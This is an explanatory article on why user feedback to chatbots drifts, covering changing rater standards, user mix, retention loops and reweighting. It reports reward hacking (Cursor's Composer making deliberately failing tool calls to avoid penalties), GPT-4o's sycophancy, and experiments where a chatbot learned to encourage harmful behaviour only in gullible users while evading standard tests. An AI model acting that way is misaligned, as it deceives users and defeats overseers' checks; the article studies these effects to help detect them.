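Feedback on a chatbot could become more or less favorable as the public joins the enthusiasts. Li and Hitt point out that early buyers of some commercial software may be especially sensitive to defects. If a chatbot's first users were also especially sensitive to defects, feedback would become more favorable as other people arrived.

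### Harsher votes on unchanged models

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether people's judgments of AI can change when the models stay the same. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then picks the better answer, declares a tie or votes that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

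Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so Chen and colleagues kept only votes on fixed versions, such as dated releases and models whose weights anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They compared votes on the same pair of models at different dates, so that differences between models couldn't affect the trend.

For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Most pairs stayed on the site for only a few months, so this trend combines many pairs whose time there overlapped. But the share also rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

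The site's overall figures don't show this. Across all models, "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over that period, the models improved enough that a typical one from the end would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from the start, counting a tie as half a win. Better answers and harsher judgments roughly cancelled out. A company's thumbs-up rate could likewise stay flat while its users became much harder to please.

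Chen and colleagues also checked whether something other than the voters had changed. The rise was 1.57 points a month after they accounted for differences in the prompts, 1.30 for easy prompts in English, 1.41 for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models, and 1.03 within the periods between changes to the voting page. These checks make other explanations less likely, but the data contain no text from the prompts or answers, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on exactly the same question. People may have asked harder questions in ways that the available labels missed.

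### Why a choice can stay the same when standards rise

A "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgment. Chen and colleagues describe the voter's standard as a threshold:

vote "both are bad" if the better answer's perceived quality < the voter's threshold

Suppose a voter thinks one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and the other 5. If their threshold for an acceptable answer is 5.5, they vote for the first. If that threshold rises to 6.5, they reject both, although they still think the first is better.

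The votes fit this pattern, at least in 2024, when people cast 92% of them. The stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend that year, while "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share had fallen by as much as 9 points during 2023 before partly recovering, but those early figures come from few votes and a small set of models.

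Voters could also have become harsher by reading more carefully. They would then think less of the same answer even if their threshold hadn't changed. Either change could produce the same votes, but the difference matters for training. The company gets better information if voters now notice false claims, but not if they have only grown used to better answers.

In either case, combining absolute judgments from different dates is risky. Suppose a company has an old answer that 80% of users liked in 2023 and an equally good new answer that 65% liked in 2024. A reward model trained on both sets of reactions would learn to score whatever was distinctive about the old answer higher. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges both answers at the same time.

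### The same voters became harsher

The trend on Chatbot Arena was slightly steeper when each voter's later votes were compared with their own earlier ones, so it can't have come only from new people. Among voters active for at least a month, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When Chen and colleagues compared votes by the same voter on the same pair, the rise was 2.30 points. The second estimate is less precise because it rests on only 11,642 votes, so the two are compatible.

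This is good evidence that a change in who votes isn't the whole explanation. But voters active for at least a month made up only 6% of the total, though they cast 29% of the votes. People who return to a website to compare chatbots may follow AI closely and get used to better models sooner than most. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice a month might not become harsher at the same rate.

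The "same voter" may not always be the same person either. The data identify voters by network address, as *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site's own paper, also did. Everyone in a university library might share one address. In March, all the votes from that address might come from students, who reject both answers 15% of the time. If half the votes in September came from staff, who reject both 25% of the time, the address's rejection rate would rise to 20%. It would look as if one voter had become stricter, when the increase came from a change in who was voting.

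Shared addresses probably don't explain most of the trend. They should be more common among the most active "voters". When Chen and colleagues removed the most active 1%, the rise within the same voter was still 1.83 points a month. Smaller shared networks, such as households, could remain in the data.

### What newcomers' harsher votes mean

People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. For the same pair of models, the chance that a voter's first vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Chen and colleagues suggest that these people were already used to better AI elsewhere.

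But this comparison involves different people, so a population shift could also explain it. For example, the newcomers of 2024 may have included more professionals who needed reliable answers and would have been just as harsh in 2023. Or everyone may have been becoming harsher at once. Some of the "newcomers" may also have been experienced voters whose network address had changed.

Although newcomers became harsher over time, they were milder than experienced voters in the same month. Votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than votes from less experienced people. If the less experienced group's share of votes rose from 50% to 80% and this gap stayed the same, the overall rate of "both are bad" votes would fall by about 0.8 points. An influx of newcomers could therefore partly hide that existing users were becoming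 harder to please.

One sudden change doesn't fit a gradual rise in standards. On 7 August 2024, a new ChatGPT model appeared on the site, and daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500. The share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs jumped by 8.7 points. The new visitors probably weren't the only cause, because the extra votes were only about 23% of the new total. If everyone else voted as before, the people casting those extra votes would have had to reject both answers about 38 points more often than the others. Without that last week, the overall trend was still a rise of 1.56 points a month.

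The cause of the long-term rise remains uncertain. If better AI raises people's standards, voters might be harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. Chen and colleagues could test this because Chatbot Arena chose which models each voter saw, and they found no such effect. Standards may adjust only after many encounters, but the study can't confirm this because it didn't measure how much AI each voter had used elsewhere.

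### Would comparisons survive a broader shift?

Comparisons may still drift. Chiang and colleagues expected the site's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. If these users keep picking the same winners, we learn little about what would happen if the general public replaced them.

In the cover letter example, every vote was a comparison, yet a change in the mix of users still reversed the result. Comparisons can reduce the effect of a rising threshold, but they don't prevent a composition effect.

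Even the test of whether rankings held steady was quite easy to pass. Chen and colleagues used the site's votes to decide which model was stronger, then measured how often the stronger model won. Programmers and retired people will probably both prefer the model whose answers are more accurate, complete and readable. Preferences between two equally competent answers, one blunt and one warm, could shift much more. Changes could also cancel out in the combined share if voters came to favour the stronger model in some pairs and the weaker one in others.

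Chiang and colleagues compared ordinary voters with experts, who fact-checked the answers in 160 comparisons. The two groups agreed 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. This suggests the site's votes were reasonably careful. But the experts were graduate students at Berkeley, so the comparison doesn't show how a broader public would have voted.

### How a company could find the cause

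Public preference data are usually too limited to show whether the raters changed or their standards did. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that the same person rarely judges the same answer twice in widely used datasets, and that many of these datasets lack dates. A company can collect both repeat judgments and dates.

An analysis could start with frozen references, which are fixed items that people judge in every period. Chen and colleagues tested this idea on 18 models that had many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting worse. The correction reduced the average upward trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

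Suppose users reject 17% of a chatbot's answers in January and 22% in July. If their rejection rate for the frozen references rises from 17% to 25% over the same period, the chatbot has probably improved by about 3 points relative to a fixed standard. The company should still keep the uncorrected figure, because users are less satisfied than they were in January.

Saved answers to saved questions make better references than frozen models, because a frozen model still gets new questions. But even with perfect references, the company can learn only that judgments have changed. To learn whether the raters or their standards changed, it also needs a returning panel of raters who judge the same references in each period, and a fresh sample of current users who judge them at the same time.

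Suppose the company in the cover letter example recruits a panel in January that matches its users at the time. Both groups choose the blunt answer 64% of the time. By July, the panel chooses it 59% of the time and a fresh sample of users 41%. The panel's 5-point fall is how much the same people's preferences changed. The remaining 18 points come from the difference between old and new users, if both groups' preferences changed by the same amount. Kitagawa's formula gave the same split, but with a panel the company doesn't need to know in advance which groups matter.

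Panel members may remember the answers, get better at judging them or drop out. The company should compare the same members' ratings in both periods. It should also occasionally test people who have used the chatbot for just as long but never joined the panel. If the two groups disagree, taking part may have changed the panel's judgments.

Individual ratings can also vary a lot without any real change in standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could have been chance. One person's score had to change by about 4.4 points before the change could be clearly distinguished from noise. A panel with this much variation would need roughly 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting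 a real shift of 0.44 points.

Zhang and colleagues also used the first ratings to tune an AI system that selected ideas for the second round. The system's apparent improvement disappeared once they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. Without that repeated idea, they could have concluded that the system had improved when the raters had become more generous.

Another option is to keep the rater the same instead of the answers. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) compared human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference, with reviews that one family of AI models wrote using the same instructions for every year. In 2018, human reviewers gave higher scores to papers whose abstracts used more long words outside the field's jargon. By 2025, this link had disappeared in the human reviews but had barely changed in the AI reviews,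 which suggests that the change came from the human reviewers and not from the papers.

A company could apply this method to old preference data, even if it never saved a set of references. The method assumes that changes in the material affect human and AI judgments in the same direction. It also can't show whether individual reviewers changed their standards. Submissions to the conference grew more than tenfold over the period, so many of the 2025 reviewers were probably new.

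Together, these records would help a company distinguish the four causes of drift:

| Cause of drift | Returning panel judging saved answers | Current users judging saved answers | Everyday feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | Little change | Changes | Changes along with groups' shares |
| Changed standards | Changes | Usually changes too | Changes even within the same group |
| Different questions | Little change | Little change | Changes overall, but little for the same kind of question |
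| New model or interface | Little change | Little change | Often changes suddenly at a release |

The patterns are clearest when only one cause is present. A new model can also raise users' standards, and the panel's judgments would then change in the following months. The company would have to keep showing the saved answers in the old interface, because a redesign could otherwise change all three columns at once.

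### Why tenure records don't settle everything

A company should also record each rater's tenure. Anthropic's one-week comparison of newer and longer-term Claude users couldn't separate the effects of practice from differences between the people. Following the same users over several months would help, but it wouldn't fully separate the two.

The difficulty is that three possible influences are tied together:

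date of the judgment = sign-up date + tenure

Someone who, by July, has been using a chatbot for six months must have signed up in January. That person's tenure can't change unless one of those dates does. Sociologists call this the age-period-cohort problem because they face it when they try to separate the effects of age, current year and birth year.

Fosse (2023), in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, explains which combinations of these effects researchers can measure. The trend within the same people combines the effects of tenure and date. The trend among successive newcomers combines the effects of sign-up date and date. If we treat the results from Chatbot Arena as exact and use a voter's first recorded vote as their sign-up date, we get:

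tenure effect + date effect = 1.90 points a month

sign-up effect + date effect = 1.25 points a month

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many answers fit. Here are three of them:

| Assumption | Tenure effect | Date effect | Sign-up effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up date doesn't matter | +0.65 | +1.25 | 0 |
| The date itself doesn't matter | +1.90 | 0 | +1.25 |
| Tenure doesn't matter | 0 | +1.90 | −0.65 |

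In the first row, everyone becomes harsher as time passes, and experience makes them harsher still. In the second, people become harsher only through experience, but each new group of users starts out harsher than the last. In the third, later arrivals are naturally milder, but everyone becomes harsher as time passes. All three explanations predict the same votes, but they have very different implications for whether a population shift is affecting the data.

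Collecting more votes wouldn't help. Even following the same people doesn't avoid the problem, because their tenure grows as the date advances, as Fosse and Winship (2019) explain in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*. *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones*, a study that faced the same difficulty, says that 50 years of proposed solutions all rely on untestable assumptions.

The problem applies only to steady trends. If users of every tenure suddenly became harsher in the same week, the company could conclude that something happened that week. It could also detect that people's judgments change quickly in their first month and then level off. To predict next month's feedback by extending current trends, the company doesn't need to separate the effects, because every row of the table gives the same forecast.

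Modest assumptions can also narrow the possibilities. If neither experience nor the passage of time makes people milder, the sign-up effect must lie between −0.65 and +1.25 points a month. That range includes zero, so the company would still need stronger assumptions or better information to tell whether later arrivals are naturally harsher or milder.

The company could directly measure what sign-up date and tenure stand for by asking newcomers about their jobs and which chatbots they have already used, and by counting how many answers each person has seen. When Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of votes each person had already cast, the rise within the same voter was 1.50 points a month instead of 1.90. If the number of votes is a good measure of experience, this suggests that experience on the site explains some of the rise.

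An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest randomly assigning people to use stronger or weaker AI, then asking everyone to rate the same saved answers. Random assignment could give the two groups the same mix of sign-up dates and tenures, so comparing their ratings would show whether using stronger AI raises people's standards.

### When working conditions affect the rater

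Stress at work could also shift the same person's judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect this happens to paid raters and call it "rater state bias". They predict that raters who spend a long time with distressing material will increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If stress affected 20% of judgments and made raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer in those cases, its overall win rate would rise by 3 points.

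The idea that stress changes raters' standards remains untested, and most of the evidence that rating is stressful comes from related jobs such as content moderation. Checking whether raters agree with one another might not reveal any such change, because the standards of a whole team under the same strain could shift together.

A returning panel would record this as a change in standards, although it might fade after a holiday. A company could look for it by having raters judge the same reference answers at the start and end of a shift, on days with many distressing prompts and on days with few. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if judgments stayed stable after researchers accounted for topic, model version and the raters' instructions.

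## What happens when a model is trained on users' reactions?

When companies train chatbots on users' reactions, the chatbots tend to become warmer and more agreeable, sometimes while getting worse in other ways. A company that switches from paid raters to users replaces the people behind part of its training signal all at once, so the signal can change much faster than it would through gradual growth. Companies haven't published results by kind of user, so it's impossible to say how much any one group contributed. But experiments with simulated users suggest that the mix of users matters, and that a group that rewards bad behaviour can change how the AI treats everyone.

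### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues wanted Meta's chatbot to learn from its users because expert raters who follow written guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. They used the hearts that people can leave on an answer by pressing and holding it. About one answer in 1,000 received a heart. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often left them at the end of a pleasant chat.

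Such a rare signal can come largely from a small part of a product's use. Suppose 10% of messages are for companionship, and users give a heart to 0.5% of the answers to those messages. If users give a heart to 0.1% of all answers, half of the hearts come from companionship.

The researchers trained the reward model on a million answers, chosen so that a tenth had received hearts. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the reward model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot also closely tracked changes in how often users left hearts when Meta tested those versions. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

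Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), based on expert raters' judgments. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
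| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. Even the version that received the most hearts got none on more than 99.8% of its answers, so the test provides little evidence of what most users thought of the change.

Training on hearts may have taught the chatbot to get hearts without giving users what they wanted. People often left hearts at the end of a chat, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending love!". In one conversation, the user typed gibberish and the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The helpfulness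 score predicts what expert raters would prefer, so its fall could instead mean that users and experts want different things and that the chatbot moved toward the users, but presumably few users of any kind wanted a chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

Han and colleagues broke down the live results by use and found that hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Everyone might like extra warmth in such conversations, or the people who have them might like extra warmth whatever they ask about. Only the second case would produce a composition effect if these people became a larger share of users. A breakdown by age, tenure or other user traits would help distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers didn't publish one.

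The experiment changed both who gave feedback and how they gave it. Expert raters had compared pairs of answers, while users reacted to single answers in their own conversations. Meta could isolate the effect of who gives feedback by asking experts and users to judge the same pairs.

### Why another Meta team limited its use of thumbs

A second team at Meta decided that thumbs data was too easy for a model to exploit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two answers. The team also built models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone would press thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes.

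The thumbs ratings misled these models in several ways. Users often ignored a clarifying question and pressed thumbs-up only on the final answer, so the models learned to prefer long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. A user's good mood from earlier in the conversation could also raise the score of a poor final answer.

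The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down also varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model could therefore predict the ratings fairly well from the kind of conversation alone, regardless of the answer's quality. If romantic role-play got 90% thumbs-up and ordinary chat got 60%, for example, an answer that nudged an ordinary chat toward romance might score higher even if the user didn't want romance.

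The team learned to be cautious partly from version 12, released after the public launch in July 2024. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long live test, the share of days on which people used the characters barely changed, and use among active users fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had raised it by 18.2%.

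Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model toward answers that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, and also a large gap between real users' and internal testers' results. This failure isn't evidence against thumbs alone, because the annotators' judgments were still the main reward.

After version 12, the team used thumbs and replies only to help rank candidate answers. The AI writes several answers to a prompt, and the highest-ranked one can become an example for it to imitate. This limits how much the thumbs can change the AI in one round, because they can only promote answers it already writes. It isn't a complete safeguard, though. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four candidate answers, and over around 10,000 steps their chatbot still learned to say "bye".

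CharacterFlywheel also reports a rare measurement of how quickly preference data can go out of date. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 61% of annotators' choices in that month's live chats. In October's chats, it predicted only 50%, no better than chance. Adding the October data to its training raised this to 64%. The team had kept the annotators' guidelines nearly the same, but the characters' answers and the conversations were different, so the drop doesn't show that the annotators' preferences changed.

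### The pull toward the latest users

Companies have a good reason to train on recent data. When Nie and colleagues trained one model on prompts from the latest version's users and another on prompts from earlier versions, the first led active users to use the characters 10.6% more. But training on recent data also makes the AI adapt quickly to whoever is currently using the product.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, can release a new version of its coding model Composer about every five hours. Each version is trained on users' responses to the one before. In live tests, this training made the AI's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

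These signals are harder to earn than a heart, since programmers usually delete code that doesn't work. Even so, Composer learned to game them. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making such requests on purpose when it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems.

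With a five-hour cycle, the mix of users providing feedback could also change several times a day. Data collected during the morning in India would come largely from different programmers than data collected during the afternoon in California. If the two groups wanted different things, each new version could lean towards the group that supplied most of its data. Cursor hasn't reported such an effect, and the programmers who use it may agree about what good code looks like. Jackson and colleagues think training on "specific populations" could help them adapt Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work.

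### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on users' reactions is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. The company prepared many candidate versions of the update and tested the most promising on a small number of users. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day.

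HH combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

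OpenAI chose to rely on the users' favourable results over the testers' impressions, and it released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Complaints about flattery followed at once. When one user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

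OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it said it believed that its changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse, because such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

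HH's extra thumbs signal can't fully explain the flattery, however. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Those updates included the version that OpenAI had just restored, which came before HH.

The episode also shows how much feedback on a model can depend on whom a company asks. Users in the test liked HH, the tone team had doubts and the most vocal users hated it. The vocal users may have had different tastes from the people in the test, perhaps because they had more experience with chatbots. But the same people could also have liked HH at first and hated it a few days later, if flattery becomes annoying over time. OpenAI hinted at this second explanation when it said it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

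OpenAI blamed the mix of reward signals, which explains the sudden change better than a gradual shift in users would. A shift in users may also have contributed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then, and more of them were asking it for deeply personal advice. If these users were also more likely to reward validation, the thumbs data would have favored flattery more as their share grew. But OpenAI published nothing about who gave the feedback.

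The two causes could have worked together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. With weights of 70% and 30%, the candid answer leads by 0.05 points. If new users then widened the gap in the thumbs signal to 1.5 points, the flattering answer would lead by 0.10. The company could fix this by giving the thumbs signal less weight, but even if that worked, it wouldn't show whether the users had changed.

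OpenAI also planned to let some people opt in to testing future models before release. Volunteers might have noticed the flattery sooner than the users in the April test did. But people who volunteer to test chatbots probably resemble the vocal critics more than the typical user, so other users might not like a model that the volunteers approve of.

### A possible shift in Claude's feedback

Researchers at Anthropic have raised the possibility that a change in who gives feedback affected their data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might lead people to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. For example, some users asked Claude to write all their romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000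 conversations.

In Claude's user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common in the feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues say possible reasons include a change in who gives feedback and growing trust in AI. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers say they can't tell from the data whether the models caused it.

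Whatever caused the rise, training a model on the thumbs ratings would have reinforced this behavior more at the end of the period than at the start.

### When some users reward bad behaviour

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users of a therapy chatbot to test what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. The users described a temptation, such as drug use or theft. Most gave good feedback when the chatbot discouraged them, but a minority gave it when the chatbot encouraged them. The descriptions of the users contained clues to which group they belonged to, such as signs that a user was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot.

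Even when 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the most reward because it pleased both. It also made the problem hard to detect, since the chatbot scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data barely helped, even when they made up as much as three quarters of it.

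In this experiment, a population shift would mainly change how many people received the harmful advice. If the susceptible group grew from 2% to 10% of users, five times as many people would get it, but the others could still get good advice if the chatbot had clues about which group each user belonged to. Without those clues, it would have to treat both groups in much the same way.

A later experiment tested that second case by changing only the mix of users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in conversations with users played by another AI. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Their share was 0%, 12%, about 25% or 50%, depending on the training run. The reward was each user's mood at the end of the conversation.

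The researchers then showed the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model sided with those posters 34% of the time, and training without validation-seekers left the rate almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the rate by 3 to 4 points.

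The model could still tell the two kinds of poster apart about as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with either kind. Asking the model to say directly if they were wrong made little difference for at-fault posters. In the runs with about 25% or 50% validation-seekers, its endorsement of them rose by an average of 11 points when they asked this and 13 points when they didn't.

This is the clearest demonstration so far that a change in who gives feedback can affect a finished AI. The effect was somewhat smaller but remained when an AI's rating of the whole conversation replaced the users' moods as the measure of satisfaction, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one way of measuring satisfaction.

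When the users' goals were visible during training, the result resembled what Williams and colleagues had found. The model sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less than it had before training. When the goals were hidden, the validation-seekers' effect on the model spread to how it treated everyone. Real chatbots probably fall somewhere between these two cases, since people's messages and stored memories reveal some of what they want.

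The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Among runs with the same share of validation-seekers, some produced increases two or three times as large as others. The simulated users also had fixed goals, whereas a real person may want comfort in the evening and a frank opinion the next morning. Nobody has measured what share of a real chatbot's users seek validation, so we can't use the result to estimate how much a change in ChatGPT's or Claude's users would matter.

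Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers report the mix of users they train on, as they would the reward itself. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the change in the study's models, so a company could easily overlook it.

### When the model changes who stays

So far, the users have shaped the model. But the model can also shape who its users are, because people who dislike its answers may leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the size of each group with a simple equation:

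users next period = current users × retention + new arrivals

Retention is the share of users who stay from one period to the next. Suppose a chatbot has 600 everyday users and 400 specialists, and 50 new people join each group every period. Retention is 90% for everyday users and 80% for specialists. After one period, there are 600 × 0.9 + 50 = 590 everyday users and 400 × 0.8 + 50 = 370 specialists.

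Each group keeps shrinking until the number who leave equals the number who join:

settled size = new arrivals ÷ (1 − retention)

This gives 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500 everyday users and 50 ÷ 0.2 = 250 specialists. As in the cover letter example, specialists prefer the blunt answer 70% of the time and everyday users 40%. If everyone sends the same number of messages and is equally likely to leave feedback, the overall preference for the blunt answer falls from 52% to 50%.

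Suppose the company trains on this feedback and its chatbot becomes warmer. Specialists like it less, so their retention drops to 70%. Their number settles at 50 ÷ 0.3, or about 167, and the overall preference for bluntness falls to 47.5%.

| | Everyday users | Specialists | Specialists' share | Overall preference for the blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600 | 400 | 40% | 52% |
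| Settled, with specialists' retention at 80% | 500 | 250 | 33% | 50% |
| Settled, with specialists' retention at 70% | 500 | 167 | 25% | 47.5% |

The majority preference switched from the blunt answer to the warm one, even though nobody changed their mind and the same number of people joined each group throughout. The next round of training could make the chatbot even warmer and drive away more specialists. The feedback would seem to confirm the company's decision, because the people who disagreed with it would have left.

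Overall retention could hide the problem too. Suppose the company has 500 everyday users and 250 specialists, and it tests a new version that raises everyday users' retention from 90% to 96% but lowers specialists' from 80% to 70%. Overall retention rises from 86.7% to 87.3%, so the company would probably release it. When OpenAI chose HH, it was tracking how often users came back, but it hasn't published those results by group.

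The loop can begin even when the groups are the same size. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with the same number of users and similar accuracy from a model that was repeatedly retrained to minimise its average error. Chance differences in accuracy made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger one. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. This collapse happens when improving the model for one group makes it much worse for the other and dissatisfied users leave quickly. If either effect is weak, the groups can remain in balance.

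Hashimoto and colleagues also asked paid workers whether they would keep using a real text-prediction tool. They assigned the workers to type tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English, using tools trained on different mixtures of the two. After collecting 1,000 responses, they simulated how the two groups would grow or shrink. With ordinary training, retention in the African-American English group was about 70%. A method that gave more weight to the examples the tool handled worst raised it to 85%. If 50 people joined each period, the higher retention would double the size at which the group levels off, from 167 to 333. But the workers only said whether they would stay, so the experiment didn't observe anyone leaving.

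For chatbots, the public evidence supports only part of the loop. Han and colleagues found that new users of Meta's chatbot who gave a larger share of answers a thumbs-down on their first day were less likely to be active in their second week. Each increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with 7% lower odds of staying. For a group in which 50% would otherwise stay, that would mean about 48% staying. The link seems modest, and it may not be causal, since people who were already losing interest might also rate answers more harshly. No public study has followed a chatbot through several rounds of training to see whether the least satisfied users were the ones who left.

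A small group of dissatisfied users can have considerable influence if they complain instead of quietly switching to another company's chatbot. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default with GPT-5, a less validating model, and some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Fortune (2026) reported the following February that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day. Yet OpenAI said it had taken some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

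## Can reweighting recover what the whole population thinks?

Reweighting can recover a population's average preference, but only if the users who leave feedback think like the silent users they stand in for. Otherwise, the error can stay large no matter how much feedback a company collects. Weighting let pollsters track an election accurately with a sample that was 93% male, but two very large vaccine surveys in 2021 were badly wrong even after weighting. The published tests of reweighting for chatbots rely on simulated feedback.

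### Two ways to calculate weights

The simplest method is post-stratification. In the cover letter example, suppose the company has 1,000 comparisons, 500 from specialists and 500 from everyday users. Specialists chose the blunt answer A 70% of the time and everyday users 40%, so A won 55% overall. But specialists send only 20% of the messages. If the company wants to represent all messages equally, it can average the two groups' win rates using their shares of the messages instead of their shares of the feedback:

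0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

It can get the same result by giving each judgment a weight:

weight = group's share of the target population ÷ group's share of the feedback

A specialist's judgment gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and an everyday user's gets 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. The 500 specialists then count as 200 people and the 500 everyday users as 800. HUMAINE similarly used census figures for its overall ranking.

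Inverse-probability weighting uses response rates instead. Specialists leave feedback on 4% of their messages, so each of their judgments stands for 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 messages. Everyday users leave it on 1%, so each of their judgments stands for 100. The 1,000 judgments therefore represent 62,500 messages, and A wins 46% of them.

The two methods give the same result here because they use the same groups. Inverse-probability weighting is more convenient when many things affect whether people respond. A company could fit a statistical model that uses the user's country and tenure and the message's topic to predict each message's chance of being rated, then weight each rating by one divided by that chance.

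Either way, the company needs information about the messages that nobody rated. It can't weight by profession, for example, if it only knows the professions of people who rated a message.

### What weighting costs

Weighting makes an estimate noisier, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. Kish's effective sample size measures this cost. It gives the number of equally weighted judgments that would be about as precise:

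effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

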